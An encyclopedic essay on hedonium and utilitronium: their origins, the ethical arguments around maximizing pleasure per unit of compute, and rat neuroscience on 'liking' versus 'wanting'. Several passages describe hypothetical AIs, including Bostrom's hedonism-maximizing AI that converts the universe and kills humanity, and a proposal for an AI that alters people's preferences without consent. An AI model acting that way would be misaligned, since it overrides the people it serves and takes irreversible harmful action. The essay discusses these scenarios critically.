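# Hedonium, utilitronium and minds optimized for welfare per unit of compute

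## What are hedonium and utilitronium, and who proposed them?

Hedonium is a hypothetical kind of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from a given amount of energy or computation. In a simple version, the hardware runs many copies of one computer program, which does nothing but feel bliss for as long as it has power. The program has no sensory input, memories or plans, and no words for what it feels. Nobody has built one, and nobody knows whether a program could feel anything. Interest in the idea comes mostly from ethics, because some well-known theories of what makes the world better seem to imply that a galaxy full of such programs would be better than any galaxy with people in it.

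### Basic terms

The valence of an experience is how good or bad it feels to the one who has it. Pleasant experiences, such as a warm bath, have positive valence, and unpleasant ones, such as a toothache, have negative valence. Experiences also differ in many ways other than valence.

Hedonism, in philosophy, is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for someone, and displeasure the only thing bad in itself. On this view, knowledge, love and health are good for a person only so far as they bring pleasure or prevent displeasure. Total utilitarianism is the view that an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, no matter whose welfare it is. Someone can hold either view without the other. A total utilitarian might think that welfare consists in getting what one wants, and a hedonist might refuse to add up welfare across people. Anyone who holds both views should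 rank outcomes by their surplus of pleasure over displeasure, regardless of whether the pleasure occurs in a person, a mouse or a computer program.

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. The same block could run a weather model or a digital mind. On the most common picture, hedonium is computronium running the right program.

A being has moral status if its interests count in their own right, and not only because somebody else cares about it. Whether status comes in degrees is disputed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, report in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that the philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks it does. On Kagan's view, an interest in avoiding a given amount of suffering weighs more if the sufferer has higher status, and status depends on psychological attributes and potentials. A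 being's moral weight is how much its welfare counts compared with a typical human's. If a blissful program had a moral weight of one thousandth, a thousand such programs enjoying a good hour would count for as much as one person enjoying the same hour. So a mind could run on very little compute and still produce little welfare per unit of compute, once its welfare is adjusted for moral weight.

### Four words for optimized matter

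People regularly mix up four words here, partly because the writers who use them have never quite agreed.

- Hedonium, as Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, defined it, is computronium optimized to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy.
- Dolorium is the counterpart for pain, computronium optimized to produce the most pain per unit of energy. Shulman modelled the two names on "hedonistic" and "dolorous".
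- Orgasmium is a cruder name for hedonium. LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, treats the two as synonyms and describes a uniform substance with limited consciousness, in permanent supreme bliss. Efficiency does not come into that description, though it is the whole point of Shulman's.
- Utilitronium is the wide term, and the slippery one.

"Utilitronium" is ambiguous because "utility" has two meanings. Utilitarians use it to mean welfare, while decision theorists use it to mean a score that ranks outcomes by how far they satisfy some agent's goals. An outcome can score highly in the second sense without anyone in it feeling anything. The AI Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* entry uses this second sense. It gives paperclips as the utilitronium of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist.

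Contributors to LessWrong's old wiki argued over how utilitronium differs from orgasmium. One objected to redirecting readers from orgasmium to the page on utilitronium. This contributor wrote that utilitronium serves the utility of whoever made it and "need not be sentient", whereas orgasmium has to experience something. Vladimir Nesov, who edited the page, replied in January 2011 that the right word for what orgasmium experiences is bliss or happiness, since utility doesn't have to be experienced.

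The Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, has a narrower definition. According to its *Hedonium* entry, some people use utilitronium to mean hedonium, and others use it for whatever state a utilitarian regards as the ultimate bearer of value, which for some utilitarians is the satisfaction of preferences. The second use is close to the most useful sense of the word, which is matter arranged to produce the most welfare per unit of resources, on whatever theory of welfare one assumes. If one assumes hedonism, utilitronium in this sense is hedonium.

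Even in this sense, utilitronium may not have to feel anything. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds with preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a particular red button at least once. If having a preference is just a matter of how a system behaves, we can attribute preferences to a machine without settling whether it is conscious. On the view that any satisfied preference adds to welfare, a large collection of such programs could then count as utilitronium even if none of them were conscious. Most preference theorists would want to avoid this conclusion, and Shulman and Bostrom list several conditions they might add. The preference might have to be reasonable, or endorsed by its owner, or accompanied by something like joy when things go well. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet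 the last two conditions.

According to the Alignment Forum's entry, no uniform arrangement of matter would be best under more complicated values. If friendship, discovery and art are all good in themselves, for example, the best use of a galaxy would presumably resemble a civilization more than a uniform block of matter.

### Where the words came from

People most often connect these ideas with David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering. In his manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which the EA Forum dates to 1995, he predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will remove unpleasant experience from the living world over the next thousand years. But the beings he describes there are very different from a program with one state. They live on "gradients" of well-being, where their moods still rise and fall with events but always stay within a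 pleasant range, and they still perceive, think and look after things.

The earliest firm date for "utilitronium" is 7 June 2010, when a LessWrong user called PeerInfinity created a wiki page for the word. In the first version, PeerInfinity linked to a page called "Utilitronium shockwave" and noted that the concept appeared in some comments on the site, so the idea, and very likely the word, was already in use. Two days later PeerInfinity noted that the titles "hedonium" and "orgasmium" redirected to the page.

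A utilitronium shockwave is the conversion of all reachable matter into utilitronium as fast as possible, so that the converted region spreads outwards at nearly the speed of light. In Pearce's best-known account, the essay *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, self-replicating spacecraft carry the process across our galaxy and then through the surrounding clusters of galaxies, until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach. It is unclear who coined the phrase. Admirers tend to credit Pearce, but his datable uses, in Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013 collected in *Social Media Pre-2014* (Pearce, 2013), come later than the wiki page. He may well have used it earlier.

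The EA Forum's entry credits Shulman with introducing "hedonium" in 2012, but the 2010 wiki note contradicts this. Shulman did give the word a definition that could be used in calculations. His blog post of 24 March 2012 came out of a small online community of utilitarians, many of whom wrote on Felicifia, a forum that Seth Baum had started around the beginning of 2007. Its contributors included Shulman, the philosopher Toby Ord and the essayist Brian Tomasik.

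Shulman wanted to know how someone who adds up pleasure and subtracts pain should value the long-term future. Life on Earth uses a minute fraction of the Sun's output, and animal nervous systems use less still. Efficient hardware could run emulations of those nervous systems for much less energy, and programmers could then streamline the software until it had just the features that maximize pleasure, or pain. It follows that if a civilization spread through the galaxy and put even a modest share of its resources into hedonium or dolorium, every human and animal on Earth would be a rounding error in the total. Shulman's approximation for the whole galaxy therefore has only two terms:

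net pleasure ≈ (expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D)

H is the number of hedons, or units of pleasure, that hedonium yields per joule, and D is the equivalent number for pain. Whether such units exist is disputed. Shulman's default guess was that H and D are equal.

Two years later, Bostrom (2014) brought the word to a much larger readership in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined an AI with hedonism as its final goal. It builds computronium and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To get more pleasure from the same hardware, it takes computational shortcuts and leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require, which could include memory, perception, language and planning. The program described at the start of this section is roughly the one Bostrom imagined.

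Pearce's utilitronium is matter and energy optimized for raw bliss. In remarks that LessWrong published as *David Pearce on hedonic moral realism*, he doubts that conventional digital computers will ever be conscious. If he is right, a galaxy of Bostrom's chips would contain no bliss.

### The utility monster and the super-beneficiary

A precursor of hedonium appeared in a 1974 thought experiment by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If a meal is worth one unit of welfare to an ordinary person and a hundred to the monster, anyone who cares only about total welfare must give the monster the meal. The same goes for the next meal, because Nozick stipulated that the monster's appetite never fades, and for everything else the person owns. If injuring the person takes fifty units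 from them and gives the monster a hundred, the injury also raises the total. Nozick thought this plainly unacceptable and counted it against utilitarianism.

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, granted in 1984 that it is hard to imagine a utility monster whose life is millions of times more worth living than the best human life. But he pointed out that a very large population, which is easy to imagine, gives much the same result. Hedonium can be a utility monster of this second kind. No single program has to feel anything beyond what a human can feel, provided that enough programs can run on the energy one person uses.

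Shulman and Bostrom find "monster" pejorative and replace it with two terms: "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and "super-patient", a being with superhuman moral status. They spend most of their paper on super-beneficiaries for two reasons. Super-patients are controversial, since some philosophers hold that humans have full moral status and that nothing could exceed it. And a super-beneficiary would have enormous moral claims even if it had only human moral status.

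Hedonium would be one kind of super-beneficiary, if its programs have welfare at all. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss very different kinds, such as digital people who live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and minds that maintain more and deeper friendships than a human could, for far longer. They argue that the problem arises for non-utilitarians too. Someone who believes in rights and would never permit the injury in Nozick's story may still think that public aid and scarce resources should go where they do the most good, in which case ordinary people could have a weak claim to both.

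### Who uses the idea, and for what

Simple happiness was used as a warning about AI before the terms "hedonium" and "utilitronium" existed. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed hard-wiring superintelligent machines to recognize expressions of human happiness and to take them as their values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later founded LessWrong, criticized the proposal in a book chapter. When Hibbard complained, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but that Hibbard's had been published. Hedonium later became a standard example of the same worry. According to the LessWrong entry, an AI told to "maximize happiness" might fill the universe with hedonium, and people who dislike that outcome cite it as evidence that happiness is not all they value.

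Bostrom also warns about how his AI defines pleasure. It takes any shortcut that leaves pleasure intact "according to its definition of pleasure". If that definition is wrong, the shortcuts could remove the feeling, and the AI would continue anyway.

Other writers use hedonium to challenge moral theories. Bostrom does this elsewhere in the same book, in passages that the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes and disputes in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). If we build a superintelligence to do whatever is morally right, and hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the machine converts the accessible universe into hedonium, and we all die because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for people and give up the other hundred billion galaxies, and he thinks this preference is compatible with placing great weight on morality. Häggström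 shares the preference but doubts that it is compatible with this. He argues that the other galaxies become hedonium under both plans, so they cannot justify sparing the Milky Way. In his illustrative figures, the choice is between 10²⁴ thriving beings in the Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ happier ones.

Pearce has used utilitronium in a similar way. Ord had objected that negative utilitarians, who give reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness, would have to support destroying the world. Pearce replied that it is classical utilitarians, who give pleasure and pain equal weight, who must convert Ord's matter into utilitronium and erase him along with the rest of human civilization. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, a post on the EA Forum, describes sometimes wanting a universe full of simulated happy lives, but notes that the lives imagined are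 always basically human. Once engineers can build very different things that feel pleasure, creating the most pleasure becomes a different goal from creating the most happy lives.

It is uncertain whether even a total hedonistic utilitarian should want hedonium everywhere. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, considers the case where each further improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last. Robots that spread from planet to planet might then do better to produce mediocre experiences and move on than to perfect each planet, although a limited time horizon raises the optimal quality of those experiences.

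Outright advocates are rarer than the discussion might suggest. *Welcome to Heaven*, a LessWrong post, is one clear example. It proposes that a friendly AI keep everyone in permanent bliss, and says the AI can change the preferences of readers who don't want this so that they do. Shulman's post works out what a certain kind of utilitarian ought to expect from the future, but makes no such proposal. Pearce's position is harder to classify. He asks whether it is really so outrageous to see the history of life as a stepping-stone to "cosmic nirvana", but also admits that utilitronium appeals to almost no one. He says that for the foreseeable future even strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients of intelligent bliss, because intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, which a uniformly blissful mind cannot do. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014),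 a collection of his LessWrong comments, he writes that if he expected a sudden leap in machine intelligence and did not much want to become utilitronium, he might regard classical utilitarian AI researchers as a severe existential risk.

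## Why would anyone want matter turned into simple bliss?

The case for hedonium is short, and most of its premises sound harmless on their own.

1. Pleasure is good wherever it occurs.
2. More pleasure is always better, without limit.
3. Only the amount of pleasure matters. It makes no difference who has it or how varied it is.
4. Very simple minds can have pleasure.
5. Very simple minds yield more pleasure per unit of resources than people or other complex minds do.

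If all of this is true, a given stock of matter and energy does the most good as simple, blissful minds.

Critics reject different steps of the argument. Moral nihilists reject it from the start because they think nothing is good or bad. Someone who thinks the value of pleasure levels off denies that more is better without limit. So does a strict negative utilitarian, who thinks our duties end once suffering is gone. Egalitarians care who gets the pleasure, and value pluralists think pleasure is only one of several things that are good in themselves, so both deny that only the amount of pleasure matters. Pearce doubts that a program on an ordinary computer could feel anything. Someone who thinks pleasure requires memory or a sense of self will expect the simplest blissful mind to be fairly large, which casts doubt on the claim about efficiency.

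The claim that only pleasure matters goes further than hedonism, which is only about what is good for someone. As *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered* notes, some hedonists allow that other things, such as beauty, have value too. They could agree that a galaxy of hedonium was full of welfare and still regret its lack of beauty. But valuing other things alone doesn't give them much reason to reject hedonium. If the value of pleasure has no limit and simple minds can produce it using very few resources, pleasure will make up most of the total value unless the value of other goods can grow about as fast.

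### Why pleasure would be good anywhere

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* that pleasure is good by definition. She imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, the scientist comes to two qualities that only the words "good" and "bad" describe accurately. Rawlette concludes that to be intrinsically good, or good as an end in itself, just is to have the felt quality the scientist calls "good", and that we wouldn't know what intrinsic value was if we had never felt pleasure or pain.

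On this view, the source of a pleasure doesn't affect its intrinsic value. Rawlette accepts that a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically as good as the pleasure of nursing an injured bird, if the two feel equally good. The torturer's pleasure is bad overall because the disposition behind it does great harm to other people. A hedonium program has no dispositions towards anyone, so this objection wouldn't apply to its bliss. Rawlette also thinks it doesn't matter whose experience it is. When she is in pain, it seems to her that anyone who could help has a reason to, because of the pain.

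Pearce holds a similar view. In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he told the interviewer Ludwig Raal (2025) that the badness of agony is self-evident to the person in agony, and that a superintelligence that could feel every creature's experience would respond to all suffering as we respond to a burning hand. But if agony is self-evidently bad, bliss ought to be self-evidently good, and Pearce, a negative utilitarian, calls this a critical challenge to his own position.

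The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, rejects this way of getting from the feel of pleasure to the conclusion that nothing else matters. He grants that our convictions about pleasure are unusually strong, and grants for the sake of argument that we know directly what it feels like. But if goodness is something beyond the natural world, introspection tells us only about the feeling, which is part of the natural world. If goodness belonged to eating bricks instead, pleasure would feel exactly the same and we would be just as sure that it was good. If goodness is instead identical to some natural property, we need an argument about which property it is, and introspection doesn't provide one. Rawlette does offer an argument, her account of where the concept of goodness comes from, but Carlsmith points out that her conclusion then depends entirely on that account,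 which we can't verify by feeling pleasure.

Carlsmith leaves open whether hedonism is true. He says there are plenty of interesting arguments for it, and he objects only to the idea that hedonists have a source of moral knowledge that other people lack.

Carlsmith compares the goodness of a hot bath with a very different intuition. Phoebe, a physicist, has stated in writing that nobody may put her in an experience machine, which would give her a somewhat more pleasant life made of illusions. Her neighbour Allan, who has been reading philosophy, drugs her and puts her in one anyway. Carlsmith reacts directly to the fact that she said no, without first asking whether her life or the world got worse. Someone who shares this reaction could accept all five premises and still refuse to turn anybody into hedonium, because the premises only rank outcomes. Deciding what we may do to people to reach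 the best outcome requires a further principle.

### What bliss is like from the inside

Carlsmith isn't a hedonist, but he defends hedonium against people who sneer at it. They tend to picture what he calls "a twitching lab rat on a heroin drip". He thinks that if they could experience the pleasure themselves, they would find it sublime, boundless, full of laughter and love, and far better than even those words suggest. He considers casual scorn for pleasure foolish, especially when the pleasure really is the best possible.

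Carlsmith argued in an earlier essay, *Actually possible* (2021), that today's peak experiences are far from the limit, and that we can get some sense of what lies beyond them by extrapolating from the best moments of our lives. This makes the picture of the rat less persuasive. The extrapolation applies less clearly to hedonium, because the best moments of most lives involve other people, music, or at least some idea of what is going on. A program with no concept of another person might feel the warmth of love without being able to love anyone.

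Pearce uses sexual ecstasy as an example. People rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it. Judging by their behaviour, most men in particular find such bliss too brief and too infrequent. Pearce asks whether anyone would want it to stop, or should want it to, if it were many times more intense and available indefinitely.

Pearce has a related answer to the complaint that such a life would be meaningless. He told Raal that severe depression drains life of meaning, and that the more intensely pleasurable an experience is, the more meaningful it seems. In one of his online posts he goes further, saying that all meaning derives from how good or bad things feel. The observation about depression is a good one, but it is about what makes life seem meaningful. A critic who thinks that meaning depends on actually achieving something will reply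 that any sense hedonium had of its own importance would be mistaken.

A hedonium program would have no means of complaining, so its lack of complaint would not be evidence either way. Human reports are better evidence, because people still speak well of ecstasy after it ends. But they are endorsing a temporary state in a life that contains other things. Wanting more of a state is also an unreliable sign of how good it feels. Rats with electrodes in their brains will press a lever for more stimulation until they collapse, and Pearce himself says that the "pleasure centers" involved are probably better described as "desire centers".

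Almost nobody looks forward to utilitronium, however good its bliss would feel from the inside. Pearce thinks this is because we expect to lose ourselves. Intuitively, if someone's matter and energy became undifferentiated bliss, the bliss wouldn't be theirs. Raising a person's baseline mood, by contrast, seems to leave most of their memories, values and preferences in place. Pearce is unsure whether the self would survive even that change, whether its survival matters ethically, or whether the idea of an enduring self makes sense. He thinks the prospect of utilitronium can motivate only a rare kind of "hyper-systematiser" who likes its simplicity.

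One of his own examples supports the explanation. He expects that most people would shrug if asked whether they would mind somebody converting a rock on the far side of the Moon into utilitronium. Nobody's self is at stake in the rock. But hardly anything else is at stake either, so the shrug fits other explanations equally well, such as that people would miss art and friendship.

### "Value conflation"

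An essayist on LessWrong argues that people who dislike hedonium misunderstand their own wants, and would like it if they saw it clearly. As a moral anti-realist, the essayist thinks there are no moral facts independent of what people value, and so can't argue that hedonium is good whether or not people like it.

The argument begins with a man called Jack, who must choose between two piles of banknotes from a distance. The larger pile is made up of $1 bills, but the smaller one is worth more because it is made up of $100 bills. Jack can't make out the denominations, so he picks the larger pile. He wants value but judges it by size, a mistake the essayist calls value conflation. If Jack had grown up in a country with only $1 bills, he might have trouble even understanding why he was wrong.

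The essayist thinks people conflate humanity with consciousness. If our descendants evolved over a million years into a new species, *Homo futuris*, that was smarter and happier than we are, most of us would care about their welfare. Being *Homo sapiens* was therefore presumably never what mattered.

The essayist tests whether variety adds value by comparing two ten-second trips. In one, you spend five seconds on a beach and are then teleported to a waterfall for five seconds. In the other, you spend all ten seconds on the beach. The essayist stipulates that every second of both trips has the same valence. Most people still feel some pull towards the trip with the waterfall. According to the essayist, this is because they imagine a little jolt of excitement when the scenery changes and add it to the stipulated valence, which already includes it. To correct for this, you can imagine that the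 waterfall is slightly less enjoyable than the beach and that novelty makes up the difference, or that you get amnesia every second and so never notice any change. The two trips should then seem equally good.

The essayist next compares an ordinary, fairly happy middle-class American life with a life of the same length spent in a chair, staring at a blank wall, with the greatest possible valence at every instant. Leaving aside anything either person does for others, the essayist prefers the life in the chair because it contains fulfilment itself, "nearly by definition", while the ordinary life has the usual markers of fulfilment. Finally, the essayist replaces the person in the chair with one of the many conscious units tiling a universe, and thinks we should still prefer the bliss.

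The warning about double counting is fair, and it shows that variety may be worthless to someone who doesn't notice it. But a person who corrects for double counting and still thinks the blank-wall life lacks something, such as any knowledge of the world, hasn't made Jack's mistake. Jack would change his mind as soon as he could read the banknotes. The essayist accepts that some readers will stay reluctant and suggests that they are making other conflations, which vary from person to person. Unless those conflations can be identified independently of the reluctance, no amount of reluctance could count against the theory.

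The conflation could also run the other way, leading us to think we want only pleasure when we want other things too. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, another LessWrong post, reports that most people decline a machine that would give them pleasure and nothing else. Since intuitions about such machines can mislead, the post also cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain has separate but overlapping pathways for wanting a thing and for liking it. Because they overlap, we usually feel pleasure when we get what we want, and so we may think pleasure was what we wanted. Rawlette could accept all of this, since it doesn't show that anything besides pleasure is *good*. It is more damaging to an anti-realist whose whole case rests on what people want.

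### Does value simply add up?

The essayist also tries to derive the conclusion from general principles, without relying on intuitions about beaches. The derivation has three steps.

1. People prefer one scenario to another because of some difference between the scenarios that we can point to and describe. The essayist calls this a weak form of consequentialism.
2. Reality can be described completely as a physical phenomenon or, equally completely, as a conscious one, in the way that a cell is both a biological and a chemical phenomenon. It follows that a full account of the experiences in a scenario leaves out nothing relevant to preference.
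3. Any value that came from a combination of experiences would be a further variable, outside the experiences themselves. Since nothing lies outside them, the value of a scenario is just the sum of the valences in it.

If *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the valences of the separate moments, the conclusion is that

value = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ

The third step doesn't follow from the other two. A complete description of some experiences also fixes the relations between them, such as their order and how far they resemble each other. In the same way, a score that gives every note and its timing fixes the melody, although no single note is a melody. Consider a rival formula that adds a bonus for variety:

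value = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ + *k* × (number of different kinds of experience)

Let every second have a valence of 1 and let *k* be 2. The beach and waterfall together score 10 + 4 = 14, while ten seconds of beach score 10 + 2 = 12. The rival formula uses only facts about experiences, and the difference between the scenarios is easy to describe, since one contains two kinds of experience and the other contains one. So the formula satisfies both of the essayist's principles. Completeness limits what we may put into the formula, but it doesn't determine how to combine the inputs. It doesn't even single out valence, because a complete description of an experience would also include whether it was an experience of understanding something.

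The essayist's definition of valence has another problem. It numbers the moments you might live again so that you predictably prefer those with higher numbers. This only ranks the moments, so 1, 2 and 3 would work as well as 1, 2 and 300, even though the sums would be very different. We also can't infer much about whole lives from a ranking of single moments. Someone might prefer any few seconds of a song's chorus to any few seconds of its verse without wanting a song that is all chorus.

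The second step is also open to doubt. It is hard to see what a complete conscious description of a lifeless planet would contain unless experience is present in all matter. Pearce believes something like this, since he thinks experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical world. Yet he told Raal that a universe of "micropixels" of intense pleasure would be very different from one with large, unified chunks of bliss. An advocate of adding up could reasonably reply that unifying the micropixels creates new experiences, which are then included in the sum. But then nobody can do the sum until they know what counts as one experience.

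Pearce's main objection to adding up pleasure and pain is that it lets one person's pleasure justify another's suffering. He imagines a genie who offers him super-exponential growth in his own pleasure in exchange for exponential growth in someone else's suffering. The pleasure eventually exceeds the suffering by any margin, so a classical utilitarian has to accept. Pearce finds this obscene and would refuse. He would also walk away from Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose delights depend on the torment of one child. These cases count against summing pleasure and pain across different people, and less directly against hedonium, which need not involve any suffering. Someone could refuse the genie and still hold that more bliss is always better when nobody suffers.

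### Happiness that costs nothing important

Someone could want some hedonium without thinking that only the amount of pleasure matters. Suppose pleasure is one good among others, simple minds can have it, and we could sometimes create it without giving up anything important. In those cases, creating it would be better than leaving matter as it is.

Many people who reject utilitarianism could accept this. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that doing good is only one of several basic duties, which also include keeping promises. *Puzzles for Everyone*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that on a view like Ross's, the duty to do good settles what we ought to do when no other duty applies. Duties such as keeping promises don't apply to lifeless matter like the rock on the Moon. Similarly, a wish list called *What would it look like for AI to go extremely well?* includes rich lives for everyone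 and strong social bonds, but also hedonium across a large part of the reachable universe, though that item ends with a question mark. Pearce's suggested compromise, a protected civilization with hedonium outside it, also combines the two.

A total utilitarian who would fill the universe with one highly optimized pattern looks a lot like a paperclip maximizer, a likeness that Carlsmith (2024) finds uncomfortable in *Being nicer than Clippy*. The modest position also avoids this likeness, because someone who wants hedonium only where it displaces nothing important can leave other people, and most of what they care about, alone.

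How far the position extends depends on the alternative to hedonium. Raal said he would choose a universe transformed by a utilitronium shockwave over one with no life in it, and Pearce agreed. That choice is easy even for a negative utilitarian, provided that neither universe contains suffering. The choice is harder for a distant galaxy than for a rock or an empty universe, because people might one day live in the galaxy, and filling it with hedonium would forgo whatever value their civilization would have had.

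## Which brain functions can pleasure do without?

Evidence about which mental faculties Bostrom's AI could leave out without losing the pleasure comes from animals and people who have lost some brain function to injury, surgery or drugs. Researchers looked for signs that they could still feel pleasure. Researchers can't yet run such tests on software, because nobody knows whether any software feels anything. The evidence is fairly good for some functions and very thin for others, and much of it comes from rats.

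### How to tell whether a rat enjoys its food

How much a rat eats, or how hard it works for food, doesn't reliably show whether it enjoys the food. A rat that ignores its food might get no pleasure from it, or might just lack the motivation to approach and eat it. Grill (2014), in *Ingestive Classics*, recalls facing this problem with Ralph Norgren in the 1970s. Some treatments made rats eat less because the animals never approached the food, so nobody could tell whether they liked the taste.

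In Grill and Norgren's taste reactivity test, a thin tube delivers a liquid directly into a rat's mouth while a camera films the rat's face. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) describes the usual results. Rats respond to sugar by rhythmically sticking out their tongues and licking their paws, and to bitter quinine by gaping, shaking their heads and rubbing their chins. Human babies also make different faces for sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born.

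Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan who has run many of these experiments, calls the pleasure reaction "liking" and the motivation to get a reward "wanting". He keeps the quotation marks because he thinks either can happen without the animal being aware of it.

### Wanting without liking, and the reverse

In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge and Terry Robinson believed it too, as they recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. The theory seemed to explain why a rat that has lost nearly all its dopamine ignores food under its nose and starves unless somebody feeds it through a tube, even though it can still walk, chew and swallow. It seemed natural to conclude that food no longer gave the rat any pleasure.

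Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989), in *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia*, tested whether rats still enjoy food after losing dopamine neurons. They injected rats with a toxin that kills these neurons, then put tastes into the mouths of animals that had stopped eating. If the rats had lost their pleasure in food, they should have made fewer positive facial expressions and more negative ones, but their expressions hardly changed.

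Berridge and Robinson later pointed out several weaknesses in that experiment. The toxin had removed only about 85% of the dopamine on average. Nobody had measured how much remained in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region deep in the front of the brain. And the brainstem can produce the same faces on its own, so the rats might have made normal faces without feeling pleasure.

For their 1998 paper, they injected 28 rats at a point where more of the dopamine fibres run close together. Twelve of the rats refused all food until the taste tests ended, 17 days after surgery. Eight of the twelve had lost over 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region next to the accumbens, and three had lost over 99% in both regions. The twelve rats made as many positive reactions to sugar as healthy rats did, and reacted more to a strong solution than to a weak one.

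Berridge and Robinson then tested whether the forebrain was still influencing the rats' facial reactions to taste. They gave eight of the rats a new sweet drink, then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick. After three such pairings, the rats gaped at the drink, as healthy rats do. Rats can't learn this aversion after surgery that disconnects the brainstem from the forebrain, so the dopamine-depleted rats' forebrains must still have been influencing their reactions. In a final experiment, the sedative diazepam increased the rats' positive reactions to sugar, as it does in healthy rats.

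The most severely depleted group had only three animals. All three learned to gape at the drink, but one kept making as many positive faces at it as before. Berridge and Robinson conclude from human studies that conscious pleasure persists after people take drugs that block dopamine. This evidence is valuable because people can tell us how they feel, but the drugs don't come close to removing 99% of anyone's dopamine.

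Studies that count rats' licks, however, suggest that pleasure may depend on dopamine. Rats drink sugar water in bursts, which get shorter when the sugar is weaker. According to *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, the dopamine blocker raclopride also shortens them, as if the drug had made the sugar less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* counters that a rat has to approach a spout and choose to drink from it, so the length of a burst depends on wanting as well as liking. This objection is reasonable, but it leaves the case for pleasure without dopamine heavily dependent on a single test. Tests of whether rats prefer sugar water to plain water don't help much. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms* reviewed such tests in rodents with brain damage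 like that of Parkinson's disease and found no clear result.

Wanting can also occur without liking, as Pearce suspected of the rats that press levers to stimulate their own brains. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that behaviour in 1954. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein later stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, one of the regions that rats will work to stimulate. The current made the rats eat avidly, but they made no more positive faces at sweet tastes than before and, if anything, made more faces of disgust. A few human patients also pressed a button repeatedly to stimulate their own brains without describing any clear pleasure. Their cases are weaker evidence than the rat experiments because the patients were ill and had electrodes in different places.

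Designers of hedonium could therefore probably leave out the pursuit of rewards, but not necessarily every kind of motivation. A rat with no dopamine still takes in what it likes and spits out what it doesn't, so it has some preference about what is in its mouth. Some philosophers think a feeling is a pleasure only if the one feeling it wants it to continue, and the rats are no evidence against this view.

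### The hedonic hotspots

If dopamine doesn't produce liking, what does? Berridge's laboratory looked for places in the rat brain where a tiny dose of a drug increases liking for sugar. In *Hedonic Hot Spot in Nucleus Accumbens Shell* (2005), Peciña and Berridge mapped the effects of an opioid drug called DAMGO across the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens. They found a site of about one cubic millimetre where the drug had a large effect. According to the US National Institute on Drug Abuse's summary, *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007), rats injected there made two to four times as many positive reactions to sugar as rats injected elsewhere in the medial shell. Their negative reactions to a bitter taste fell by 25%.

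To draw such a map, researchers need to know how far the drug spread from the needle. They slice the brain, stain the slices for Fos, a protein that active neurons often make, and measure the cloud of stained cells around the injection site. They then mark each rat's site on a map. The size of the mark shows the average size of the cloud, and its colour shows how much the drug changed the rat's reactions. The edges of the marks are approximate. *Controlling feeding behavior by chemical or gene-directed targeting in the brain* notes that the drug may not have acted directly on the stained cells, since opioids can either excite or inhibit neurons in the accumbens.

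Researchers have since found similar hotspots in the brainstem, two areas of the cortex, and the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) found another in a region that receives signals about smell. They injected DAMGO and two other drugs, on separate days, into the inner front part of this region in 13 rats. The drugs raised the number of positive reactions to weak sugar water to 173%, 183% and 198% of the number after an inactive injection. In another 12 rats, they injected DAMGO a millimetre or two further out, and positive reactions fell to 61%. *Opioid hedonic hotspot in nucleus accumbens shell* describes a similar "coldspot" in the rear half of the medial shell, where three types of opioid stimulation cut liking to about half. The effect of these drugs on liking therefore depends on the circuit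 they act on, not just on whether neurons there can respond to them.

The hotspots that Berridge's group has studied seem to amplify pleasure rather than produce it on their own, so copying a cubic-millimetre hotspot without the rest of the rat might not make hedonium. Murata and Berridge watched their rats after the drug injection and before the sugar arrived, and saw no positive reactions. The drug worked only in combination with a taste. The rats might have felt mild pleasure that didn't show on their faces, so this doesn't prove that the drug alone produces no pleasure. It is still a reason to doubt that pleasure can do without perception. A hotspot may need some signal to amplify, even if an engineer could supply an artificial one.

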